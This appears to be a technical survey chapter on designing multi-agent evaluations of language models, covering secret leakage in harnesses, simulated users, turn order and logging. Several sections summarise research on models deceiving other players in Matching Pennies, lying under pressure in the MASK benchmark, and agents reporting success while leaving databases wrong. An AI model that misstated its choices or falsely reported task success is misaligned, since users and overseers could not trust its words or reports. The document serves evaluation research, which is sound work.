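In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. They compared debate with letting a weaker judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where both sides saw the whole question. The gains in Khan's experiment may therefore be weak evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the information but lacks the skill to use it.

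### How secrets leak

All these experiments depend on the harness keeping each secret from the right participants. The simplest way to fail is to store every message in one shared history, because the buyer's next prompt will then include the seller's private instruction, "do not go below 60". Separate histories prevent this, provided nothing else copies text between them. For instance, a program that summarises long conversations may read both histories and write a single summary for both sides.

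Private reasoning can also reach other participants by accident. Khan's debaters could reason in a scratchpad between special tags, and the harness removed that text before anyone else saw the reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) similarly hides the simulated user's planning from the model under test. A filter that relies on tags may fail if a model omits the closing tag, and a buyer would then read the seller's private note, "I can go down to 60, but I'll open at 95".

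Agents with tools have more ways to find a secret. A list of files might include one called `seller_floor_60`, or a search for the bicycle in a shop's database might return the reserve price along with the colour. Error messages can also leak information. If a harness enforces the floor and sends both sides "offer rejected: below the seller's minimum", the buyer learns that the floor is higher than its offer.

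In SHARDED, the conversation ends as soon as the model gives a correct answer. A model that knew this stopping rule could infer from the arrival of another message that its last answer was wrong.

Leaks are easy to miss in a transcript. A buyer that opens with a bid of 61 may have seen the seller's floor price, or it may just be bargaining hard. Participants can also reveal their own secrets, as simulated users sometimes do, but the researcher can record that as behaviour and doesn't need to fix the harness.

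### Changing only the secret

A researcher can test for leaks without interpreting anyone's behaviour. The idea is to run the same episode twice with different secrets, then compare the prompts of a participant who shouldn't know them. In the bicycle test, the floor might be 60 in the first run and 75 in the second. If s and s′ are the states at the same step of the two runs, the buyer's views should be identical:

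V(s, buyer) = V(s′, buyer)

A live model playing the seller would spoil the comparison, because it may ask for more when its floor is 75. The seller writes first, so the buyer's prompt would then change for a legitimate reason before the buyer's first turn. The researcher should therefore replace both sides with scripts that send the same messages in both runs and never mention the floor. Any remaining difference in the buyer's prompts comes from the harness, the scaffold or the tools.

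Some differences are harmless, such as the time of day or a random file number. To identify them, the researcher can first run the episode twice with the same floor, then fix or mask whatever changes. If a language model writes summaries or acts as the controller, its wording may vary even when the secret stays the same, so the researcher has to repeat both versions many times and check whether the differences depend on the secret.

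The comparison should use the text sent to the model, along with every tool result, because a copy of the prompt saved by the controller won't include a secret that the scaffold adds later. If an agent can explore its workspace, the script should also list the files, open those the agent has permission to read, and query the database.

Searching the buyer's prompts for "60" is quicker than the swap but less reliable. Unlike the swap, it would miss a leak phrased as "the seller can accept 40 less than your maximum" and raise a false alarm whenever someone happened to bid 60.

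The test covers only the paths that the scripts follow. A harness may pass in an ordinary episode and still leak the floor in an error message, so the scripts should also send invalid offers, unfinished reasoning tags and messages long enough to trigger a summary. For the common-knowledge condition, the researcher can instead change a limit and check that both sides' prompts change. If only one prompt changes, the announcement didn't reach the other side.

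## Who should play the other roles?

The scripts that check a harness for leaks are poorly suited to bargaining, because they send the same messages whatever the other side writes. If the model under test plays the seller in the bicycle test, the researcher can also have a simulated user, another model under test, or a person play the buyer.

| Buyer | What repeats from run to run | What the buyer can respond to | What can distort a comparison of two sellers |
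|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Every message | Only what its programmer foresaw | The script may happen to suit one seller's way of bargaining |
| Simulated user | The instructions, but not the wording | Anything the seller writes | The simulator's mistakes and habits may help one seller more than the other |
| A copy of the seller, or another model under test | The rules and price limits | Anything the seller writes | Each price depends on two models |
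| Person | The instructions | Anything the seller writes | People differ, and they learn from earlier episodes |

### Self-play, mixed pairs and swapped roles

When a model bargains with a copy of itself, the two copies earn a combined 40 points from every sale, however well the model bargains. Self-play therefore can't show which of two models negotiates better, but it can show how often a model reaches a deal with itself and how the two roles divide the gain.

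To find the better negotiator, the researcher has to pair the models with each other. Their roles then affect their scores, because the seller in the bicycle test has the large advantage of making the final offer. In these hypothetical results, every episode ends in a sale, so the buyer earns 40 minus the seller's points.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's average points |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 26 |
| Y | X | 24 |
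| X | X | 30 |
| Y | Y | 20 |

If X only ever played the seller, X would seem to beat Y by 26 points to 14. But when they swap roles, Y wins by 24 to 16. Over both roles, X averages 21 points and Y averages 19, so most of X's lead in the first pairing came from being the seller. (The seller also writes first, so this advantage includes any effect of the turn order.)

The self-play rows add something that the swap alone hides. Suppose the seller's points follow

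S(i, j) = m + aᵢ − bⱼ

where m is a constant, aᵢ is model i's skill as a seller and bⱼ is model j's skill as a buyer. The swap gives only the difference in total skill, S(X, Y) − S(Y, X) = (a_X + b_X) − (a_Y + b_Y) = 2. With Y as the buyer both times, S(X, Y) − S(Y, Y) = a_X − a_Y = 6, so X is 6 points better at selling. It must then be 4 points worse at buying. The formula assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on its opponent, which the researcher can check by adding a third model.

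Swapping roles makes sense when both roles are under test. But in a customer-service test, the researcher wants to know only how well a model serves customers, so every agent should face the same simulated user. If each agent talked to a copy of itself instead, a weak agent might score well because its copy was an easy customer.

### A customer with private instructions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the simulated user is instructed to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt and sad, and her messages are very brief.

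The simulated user, GPT-4 in the original version, sees these instructions and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. The agent sees the conversation, the shop's policy and the results of its own tools, but not Mei's instructions. It has to find the order, explain that she must choose because the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, tell her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and process the return. The episode ends when the simulated user sends a stop signal.

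The harness then computes the score as

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the two amounts. If either is 0, the agent fails the task.

This check works only if the private instructions lead to a single outcome. If they didn't state Mei's preference, the simulated user might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next, and the harness would mark one run wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguities. A score of 1 still doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy, since it might have processed the return without asking Mei to confirm. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reports that τ-bench still contains some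 unsolvable tasks and some without a single fixed answer.

### A customer who can act

The customer in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom support tasks in which the customer has a simulated phone. The simulated customer has 15 tools for reading the phone's state and 15 for changing it, while the agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records. If the customer's mobile data isn't working, the agent may have to ask the customer to check the status bar and turn off airplane mode, because it can't do either itself. Some changes affect both sides. For example, when the agent enables roaming on the account, the customer's phone can start to roam. At the end, the harness checks the resulting state, such as whether the phone has a connection.

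The tools also make the simulated user more reliable, because it can look up the phone's state instead of inventing an answer. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user's error rate was 16% in telecom (6% for critical errors) and 40% in retail (12% for critical errors). They deliberately kept the customer's role easier than the agent's. The simulated user acts only when the agent asks, since a customer who could diagnose the phone alone wouldn't need support.

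The researchers also tried removing the simulated customer and giving the agent the phone's tools as well as its own. Agents' success rate was about 20 percentage points higher this way than when they had to guide a customer. The researchers attribute the difference to communication and coordination, though some of it may come from the simulated customer's own errors.

### One agent with seven simulated users

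*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and changed only the model playing the customer. Each of seven simulated users ran once through the same 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into a list of pass-or-fail criteria and later graded the conversations against them.

| Simulated user | Agent's mean score (%) | Episodes in which the simulated user met every criterion (%) |
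|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 59.9 |

The same agent's score therefore varied by 15.2 points. With one run per task, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole range. The simulated user also broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successful episodes, so a good score didn't mean that the simulated user had followed all of them.

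The simulated user's most common fault was giving information too early. Its instructions are to wait until the agent asks, but it opened one telecom conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent then didn't need to ask who was calling. It could still reach the same final state, so it received the same score for less work.

Jain and Sandhu compared episodes with and without early disclosure for the same simulated user and kind of task. With early disclosure, the agent's success rate was only 4.3 points lower on average, and the median difference was slightly positive. Among successful episodes, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when there was early disclosure. The researchers didn't assign early disclosure at random, so some of these differences may come from the tasks in which it happened. The effect was much easier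 to see when the simulated user strayed from its goal, where the success rate was 51.5 points lower.

The grading has gaps too. In telecom, the researchers also compared the simulated user's actual tool calls with the changes it should have made to the phone. They found 54 episodes with a missing change, and in 23 of those the simulated user had still passed every grading criterion.

### The same tasks with people

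A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They also ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people but did better with most general-purpose simulated users, with success rates as high as 77.8%.

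People gave information a little at a time. When the agent asked for a name and postcode to return an air purifier, one person wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and apologised for not remembering the order number. The person took eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" appeared in 15% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's.

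The exceptions were four models trained specifically to imitate users. The agent did worse with them than with people, which the researchers attributed to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions.

Asking a simulated user to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

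The comparison wasn't perfectly matched. People could see some of the agent's tool calls, which the simulated user never sees, and the researchers discarded conversations in which a model judged that the person had role-played badly. Both differences could have raised the agent's success rate with people. If so, the simulated users inflated the agent's success rate by more than the comparison showed.

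Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks but a wider range of people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four out of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The researchers had sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent solved them in five runs with GPT-4o as the simulated user. They then measured how far the success rates with people differed from those with the simulated user:

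calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate at level i with people, sᵢ is the success rate at that level with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the level's share of the conversations with people. Taking the difference at each level stops an overestimate on some tasks from cancelling an underestimate on others.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, close to the 50% with the simulated user, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks the agent had never solved with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Part of that gap may be chance, because an agent can fail a task five times and still be able to solve it. On tasks it had solved in three of five runs with the simulated user, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

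The agent also succeeded more often with White speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of conversations) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Because the study included only these two combinations of race and dialect, it can't separate their effects. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

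The simulated user's calibration error was also higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). Telling it to be less polite reduced the error for the first group but increased it for the second. A single simulated user may therefore need different corrections for different groups of customers.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with the simulated user and 45 with people to find out who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone in 49% of failures with the simulated user but only 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood their instructions or only partly followed them. Some of those mistakes probably come from playing a role, since real customers don't have to memorise what they want. But a developer who studied only simulated failures could still miss the need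 to help confused customers.

### Making simulated users less predictable

Tests with cooperative simulated users can miss failures that occur only after an unusual reply. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a harness that saves the whole state before each customer turn. A language model picks a turn where a different reply might change what the agent does and writes three alternatives. The harness then restores the saved state and continues with the alternative least similar to the original reply. An auditing model can go back in a similar way, but in this method the customer's original goal is supposed to stay the same.

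Six full conversations per airline task exposed at least one failure in 40 of the 50 tasks, while two full conversations and four branches exposed failures in 43. Branching helps find weaknesses, but the share of failed conversations no longer estimates how often the agent fails with ordinary customers, because the harness deliberately chooses unusual replies.

### Can a biased simulated user still rank agents correctly?

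Many researchers need to know which agent is better more than they need its exact success rate. Suppose agent i succeeds with people at rate hᵢ, and a simulated user overstates that rate by eᵢ. The measured difference between two agents is then

sᵢ − sⱼ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ)

If a simulated user raises two agents' success rates by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. For example, if agent A succeeds with 64% of real people and agent B with 58%, adding 14 points to both gives 78% and 72%, and A still wins. But B may be bad at asking questions and gain more from a simulated user who volunteers everything. If A gains 5 points and B gains 16, B wins by 74% to 69%.

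Early disclosure could easily cause such a reversal. It hardly changed GPT-5.5's success rate, but a weaker agent might gain more from it, and Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent. The two studies with people don't settle the question either, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of the simulated users largely held, but this doesn't show whether a simulated user ranks agents correctly.

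More direct evidence comes from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which used six simulated users to rank nine agents on 351 tasks. The tasks came from real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The reference ranking was based on users' reactions in about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. A model judge labelled these reactions, such as accepting or correcting the work, and the agents with the best reactions ranked highest.

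The best simulated user scored 0.67 for agreement with this ranking on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and random guessing averages 0. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so without ties, 0.67 means that 30 pairs were in the right order and 6 were reversed. A simulated user built on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44, or 26 pairs in the right order. Yet it imitated real users more faithfully, scoring 87 against 79 for matching their general behaviour, and 83 against 74 for preserving each user's goals, requirements and manner. Choosing the most lifelike simulated user would therefore have produced a less accurate ranking of the agents.

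One example suggests how rankings can go wrong. A user wanted a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered two image files, while another supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

Existing quality checks can miss such biases. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, including an instruction to favour one agent. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six faults, but none detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

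These results suggest that a biased simulated user can get most comparisons right, but they come from one reference ranking. The same model judge also labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its biases could have inflated the agreement between the rankings. Closely matched agents are the most likely to change places, because a small difference in the errors can reverse their order.

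Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. But a small set can confirm only large differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 64% and 58% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,000 independent conversations with each agent.

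## Does the order of turns change the result?

In the bicycle test, the seller writes the first message and makes the final offer, so two models that swap roles also swap turns. A researcher has to change the turn order while keeping the roles the same to find out how much the order matters. Researchers have tried this with bluffing games, debates and chains of models that pass an answer along. The order usually mattered, but the advantage didn't always go to the same position.

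### Moves made at the same time

The moves in the bicycle test alternate, whereas in a simultaneous game nobody sees the others' current moves before choosing. This difference can decide who wins. In Matching Pennies, two players each pick A or B, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. Neither can count on winning more than half the time when both pick at once, but if one picks first and the other sees the pick, the second player always wins.

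A controller can run simultaneous moves even though it calls the models one after another, because only what each participant knows matters. The controller freezes the state, shows every participant its view of that frozen state, hides the replies, and applies them together once it has them all:

```
frozen = copy(state)
for each role:
    move[role] = parse(call(participant[role], V(frozen, role)))
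state = U(state, all moves)
reveal the moves
```

Suppose the buyer and the seller each name one price, and the bicycle sells for the average of the two if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. If the seller asks for 80 and the buyer bids 90, the bicycle sells for 85. A buyer that had seen the asking price first could have bid 80 and saved 5.

PettingZoo, an open-source library of environments for training several agents together, runs its games in an "agent-environment cycle". The environment selects one agent, gives it an observation and any reward since its last turn, receives its action, updates the game, and selects the next agent. A simultaneous game fits into this cycle if the environment stores each action and changes nothing the other agents can see until every agent has acted.

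If the code updates the state inside the loop over agents, the seller's price of 80 is already there when the controller builds the buyer's view, so the buyer moves second in a game that was meant to be simultaneous. If the code also scores inside the loop, it may calculate the seller's points from the buyer's bid in the previous round. When two agents try to book the last free appointment and the code always processes their requests in the same order, the same agent always gets it. The harness could instead refuse both requests or draw lots with a recorded seed. The controller also has to finish all retries before it reveals any move, because otherwise a buyer that sent an unreadable bid could correct it after seeing the seller's price.

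The scripted leak test, with the seller's price as the secret, can expose most of these faults. Calling the buyer first instead of the seller is another check, and it should not change the result.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines turn-taking and independent moves in one episode. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots, and three of them at a time have to find a slot for a meeting. They first take turns sending messages. Each of the three then receives a frozen snapshot of its own calendar and submits its bookings independently. The harness checks each submission against that agent's calendar alone, so an error message shouldn't reveal what the others chose. It then checks whether all three picked the same slot.

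### A message before or after the other player's choice

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, used turn order to test whether models mislead another player without being told to. They gave 18 models a version of Matching Pennies. In the default order, the model picks A or B and writes any message to the other player, who then picks. In their example, the model earns 20 points and the other player none if both pick A. A model that has picked A therefore gains if the other player expects B, and the model in the example writes "I've decided to choose B."

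In the reversed order, the other player picks first, so the message comes too late to influence the choice. The two prompts differed only in how they described the order of play, and neither mentioned deception.

Each model played 144 times in each order. To keep the prompt's layout from affecting the result, Taylor and Bergen varied the order of the payoffs and of the two options. This gave 48 arrangements, and they ran each one three times. A language model and a person who didn't know the condition both labelled the action that each message claimed, and a second person labelled the messages on which they disagreed. A trial counted as a misrepresentation only if the message named one action and the model had picked the other.

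Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often when the message could still influence the other player. If the order made no difference, 18 tests at the 5% level would produce about one such result by chance. For nine of the eleven, the p-value was below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after a strict correction for 18 tests. The same eleven models misrepresented their choice more often in Matching Pennies than in a control game where every outcome paid zero. The tests were one-sided, so they couldn't detect a model that misled more when its message could no longer influence the other player.

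This is good evidence that these models' messages depend on whether a false one could benefit the sender. A model that mixed up A and B at random, or bluffed out of habit, should have sent false messages about equally often in both orders.

The results don't show that any model intended to deceive. Taylor and Bergen call a message deceptive when it is false and would help the model reach its prompted goal if a trusting reader acted on it. They compare this to a bird feigning injury, a behavior that need not involve any intention, and write that their results don't bear on whether models scheme for goals of their own. A model might have learned from its training text that players bluff before the other side moves and tell the truth afterwards.

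The main measure was whether the message matched the model's choice, so the results don't show that the false messages won any points. The reversed order also puts the other player's pick before both the model's pick and its message. A third order, in which the model picks, the other player picks and the model then writes its message, would isolate the effect of the message's timing.

Models that did better on a test of causal reasoning tended to change their behaviour more between the two orders, with a correlation of 0.59 across 17 models. The paper calls this significant but prints a p-value of 0.12, probably a misprint, since such a correlation would normally give about 0.01. The correlation with a second reasoning test was not significant. Many of the models, such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models would mislead.

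### The first speaker in a debate

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debate multiple-choice questions. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything said before its turn, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten pairings of a weaker and a stronger model on 798 questions, with the stronger model speaking either first or last.

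They also asked each model for an answer on its own, which let them measure influence. When the two sides disagreed beforehand and the group adopted one side's answer, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last.

The group's accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% with the stronger model first to 66.4% with it last. Only about 45% of questions counted towards the influence measure, so a 21-point change affects roughly 9 questions in every 100. On some of those, the weaker model was right or both models were wrong. In either order, the group did better than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%.

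I doubt that all of this comes from speaking first. When the stronger model speaks last, it has just read answers from two copies of a weaker model. Those answers may well agree, so the stronger model may also be giving in to a majority. Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the two copies next to each other and didn't test the stronger model in the middle. In a follow-up where the stronger model still spoke last, they told it to be less agreeable, and its influence rose by 9.6 points, almost half of what it had lost by speaking last.

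The first speaker also does better in a debate between two agents, where there is no majority. In Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), *Beyond Inefficiency*, one agent argued for a proposal and the other against it, each trying to convince the other. The agent that started won 68% of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, 66% with GPT-OSS 120B and 60% with Mistral 24B. These figures average over debates started by either side, and the advantage was significant for both sides with every model. The experiment mainly tested the effect of insults, but the first speaker had an advantage whether or not the debate was toxic.

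Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold relate the starter's advantage to models' tendency to agree with what others have said. The second speaker is also the first to read an opposing argument, so it gets the first chance to concede. That alone would give the starter only a small advantage. If each agent had a one in eight chance of conceding whenever it replied, debates would average about eight turns, close to the actual average for polite debates, and the starter would win 53% of the time. The actual advantage was larger, so the opening argument may also influence the rest of the debate. However, this calculation assumes a constant chance of conceding, which probably changes as a debate goes on.

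### When speaking first reveals more

In CalBench, where agents try to keep their calendars private, those that speak first reveal more. Zou and colleagues measured how much the other agents learned about each calendar. After every meeting, they used a separate prompt to ask each agent how its beliefs about the others' slots had changed, and counted only changes towards the truth. On this measure, which roughly counts slots, first speakers lost 4.71 units of privacy per meeting and later speakers lost 3.78. The difference was significant for six of the seven models.

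The first speaker often has to suggest slots, or rule some out, before it knows how much the others will reveal. Speaking first brought no scheduling benefit, since the excess cost of rearranging its calendar was about the same as for later speakers (1.84 against 1.86). The leakage measure relies on agents' reports of their own beliefs and probably understates the leakage, since a separate model judge found more in the messages.

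### Why the last speaker sometimes matters more

In Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), *Everyone Contributes!*, three small models answer a question one after another. The setup is a sequential public-goods game, in which each player bears the cost of its own effort and all share the benefit of the result. The researchers trained a small network for each model to choose settings such as temperature and answer length, with rewards that encouraged every model to contribute. Each model then saw either only the previous answer or all the earlier ones. (If the models saw none of the others' answers, the researchers note, the game would become a simultaneous one.)

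The table shows the accuracy of all six orders on 100 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Order | Sees the previous answer (%) | Sees all earlier answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, SmolLM2, Qwen | 78 | 72 |
| SmolLM2, Qwen, Llama | 76 | 76 |
| SmolLM2, Llama, Qwen | 75 | 69 |
| Qwen, SmolLM2, Llama | 74 | 77 |
| Qwen, Llama, SmolLM2 | 56 | 49 |
| Llama, Qwen, SmolLM2 | 48 | 44 |

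When each model saw only the previous answer, accuracy ranged from 48% to 78% depending on the order of the same three models. Almost all of that range depends on whether SmolLM2 comes last. SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters, while the others have 8 billion each, and it scored at most 41% on its own. The four orders in which it doesn't come last differ by at most 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions.

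SmolLM2 hurts the group's result so much in last place because the last model's answer becomes the group's answer. If SmolLM2 goes first, the other two can correct its answer, but if it goes last, its answer stands even if both of them disagree. In Xu and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the last speaker has only one vote out of three, while the other two see the first speaker's argument before giving their own. A researcher could also score Liang and colleagues' chain by majority vote over the three answers to see how much SmolLM2's position still matters.

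Some experiments on order vary where views appear in the prompt rather than who speaks when. Xu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who collected the agents' views independently, then varied the order in which the agents read them before updating their answers. Views placed later had more influence. An agent's place in that order couldn't affect what the others had already written, whereas the first speaker in a sequential debate can influence what everyone else says. The two results are compatible because a model may give more weight to the last view in its prompt even though the first speaker has already influenced that view.

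The researcher could separate the effects of going first and going last in the bicycle test by having the buyer write first in half of the episodes while the seller still makes the final offer.

### Running every order

Suppose models A and B play a game without draws, and A wins 60% of episodes when it moves first and 44% when it moves second. Its average and its order effect are

average = (60 + 44) ÷ 2 = 52

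order effect = (60 − 44) ÷ 2 = 8

A therefore wins 52% overall, with 8 points more when it starts and 8 points fewer when B starts. A researcher who always let A start would report that A won by 60% to 40%, while one who always let B start would report that B won by 56% to 44%. Counterbalancing (here, running both orders equally often) gives A a much smaller lead of 52% to 48%.

Both orders need the same number of episodes, or the researcher has to correct for the difference. If faults leave 300 episodes with A first and 100 with A second, pooling them gives A 56%. Averaging the two rates with equal weight gives 52% again. If the participants remember earlier episodes, the researcher should also start half of the series with A first and half with B first.

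Counterbalancing removes the bias from turn order but not the noise. About 150 episodes in each order give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 44% at the usual 5% level. Distinguishing A's average of 52% from 50% would take nearly 5,000 episodes.

The average can also hide a large difference between the two orders. If A won every episode as first player and 4% as second, it would average 52%. Someone who wants to use A in a product where it always replies second needs the 4% figure, so a report should give the result for each order as well as the average.

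In *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran every pair of models in both move orders. They used three strategy games in which the models also alternated between attacking and defending. The bicycle test needs four combinations to cover both role and order, because either model can be the seller and either the seller or the buyer can write first.

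With three participants, there are six speaking orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. In general, n participants have

n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1

orders. At 100 episodes per order, a full set takes 600 episodes for three participants, 2,400 for four and 12,000 for five. If three participants can also take three different roles in any arrangement, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations.

A researcher who can't run every order can choose a balanced subset. With three participants, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each participant in every position once. But B speaks directly after A in two of these orders, and A never speaks directly after B. If A's arguments are especially persuasive, this will disadvantage B more than C. Adding the other three orders fixes this. With four participants, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough to put each participant in every position once and directly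 after each of the others once.

| Participants | All orders | Orders in a balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 |
| 6 | 720 | 6 |

A subset like this balances positions and immediate neighbours, but it may miss an effect that depends on the whole sequence, such as a speaker accepting a weak answer after two earlier speakers have endorsed it.

Balancing only some speaking positions across agents limits what researchers can compare. Zou and colleagues balanced how often each agent in CalBench spoke first, but the second and third positions were tied to particular agents. They therefore combined those two positions into "later speakers", and they can't tell from their data whether speaking third protects privacy better than speaking second.

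## What can researchers observe once the conditions are fixed?

Suppose the seller in the bicycle test writes "I can't go below 75" and then makes a final offer of 68. A reader can't tell from the message alone whether the seller was bluffing or had lost track of its floor. The harness can help distinguish the two because it set the floor, delivered the seller's instructions, and received both the message and the offer.

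### Five separate records

At each step, the harness can store what the participant saw, the messages it sent, the action it took, any reasoning that the model's provider makes visible, and the true state of the test. Many questions need at least two of these records, which a researcher can match up afterwards if every entry has a step number.

| Question | Records to compare | In the bicycle test |
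|---|---|---|
| Did the participant break an instruction? | View and action | The seller received a floor of 60 and sold for 55 |
| Was a claim false? | Message and state | The seller claims a floor of 75, but the stored floor is 60 |
| Did the participant have the correct information? | Message and view | The floor of 60 was in the text that reached the seller |
| Did it keep its word? | Message and later action | The buyer promises to accept 80, then refuses it |
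| Did it plan to break its word? | Reasoning, message and later action | The buyer's reasoning before the promise mentions refusing |

Taylor and Bergen's deception experiment, for example, depended on comparing each message with the model's actual pick.

The final state of the database is worth checking even when every action looks valid. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 tasks in simulated businesses, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They sorted the failed attempts by the most prominent visible sign of trouble. In 10.3% of failures, averaged over 14 models, the agent had successfully changed a record but left the database in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. These failures would not show up in a log that only recorded whether each command ran. The researchers treat their labels as descriptions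 of the failures, not explanations. For example, an agent that updates the wrong booking may have misread the request or looked up the wrong customer.

### False or mistaken?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believed something else, and none of the five records contains beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first gives a model a reason to misstate a fact, such as the United States poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. It then estimates the model's belief by asking about the fact three times in separate, neutral prompts, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the statement with the belief and the belief with the truth.

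If the true rate was 11.4%, a model that believes this and writes 4% has lied. A model that believes the rate was 4% and writes 4% is honestly mistaken. A model that believes it was 4% but writes 11.4% has lied, even though its statement is true. A test that only compared statements with the facts would misclassify the last two cases.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Among the ten models in their published list, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The models are too old for these rates to describe current ones, but the results show that more accurate models are not necessarily more honest.

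The method assumes that a model believes the same thing in the neutral conversation as it did under pressure. A harness can make the two situations more alike by copying the seller's history up to the point just before its claim, asking the copy for its floor, and then deleting the copy. The seller in the real episode never sees the question. If the copy answers 60, the seller probably had the right figure available when it wrote 75, but this doesn't show what it intended.

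### Promises and orders in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, up to seven players fight for control of Europe in the years before the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate in public or in private. They then submit orders to their armies and fleets simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy. It turns the map into text. For an Italian army in Venice, the prompt lists the possible orders, the neighbouring territories, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that Italy doesn't hold, with the route to each. The model replies in the game's standard notation, such as "A Par-Pic" to move an army from Paris to Picardy, and a game engine works out the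 results. If a reply is late, malformed or illegal, the harness tries again, and if that fails, it makes the unit hold its position.

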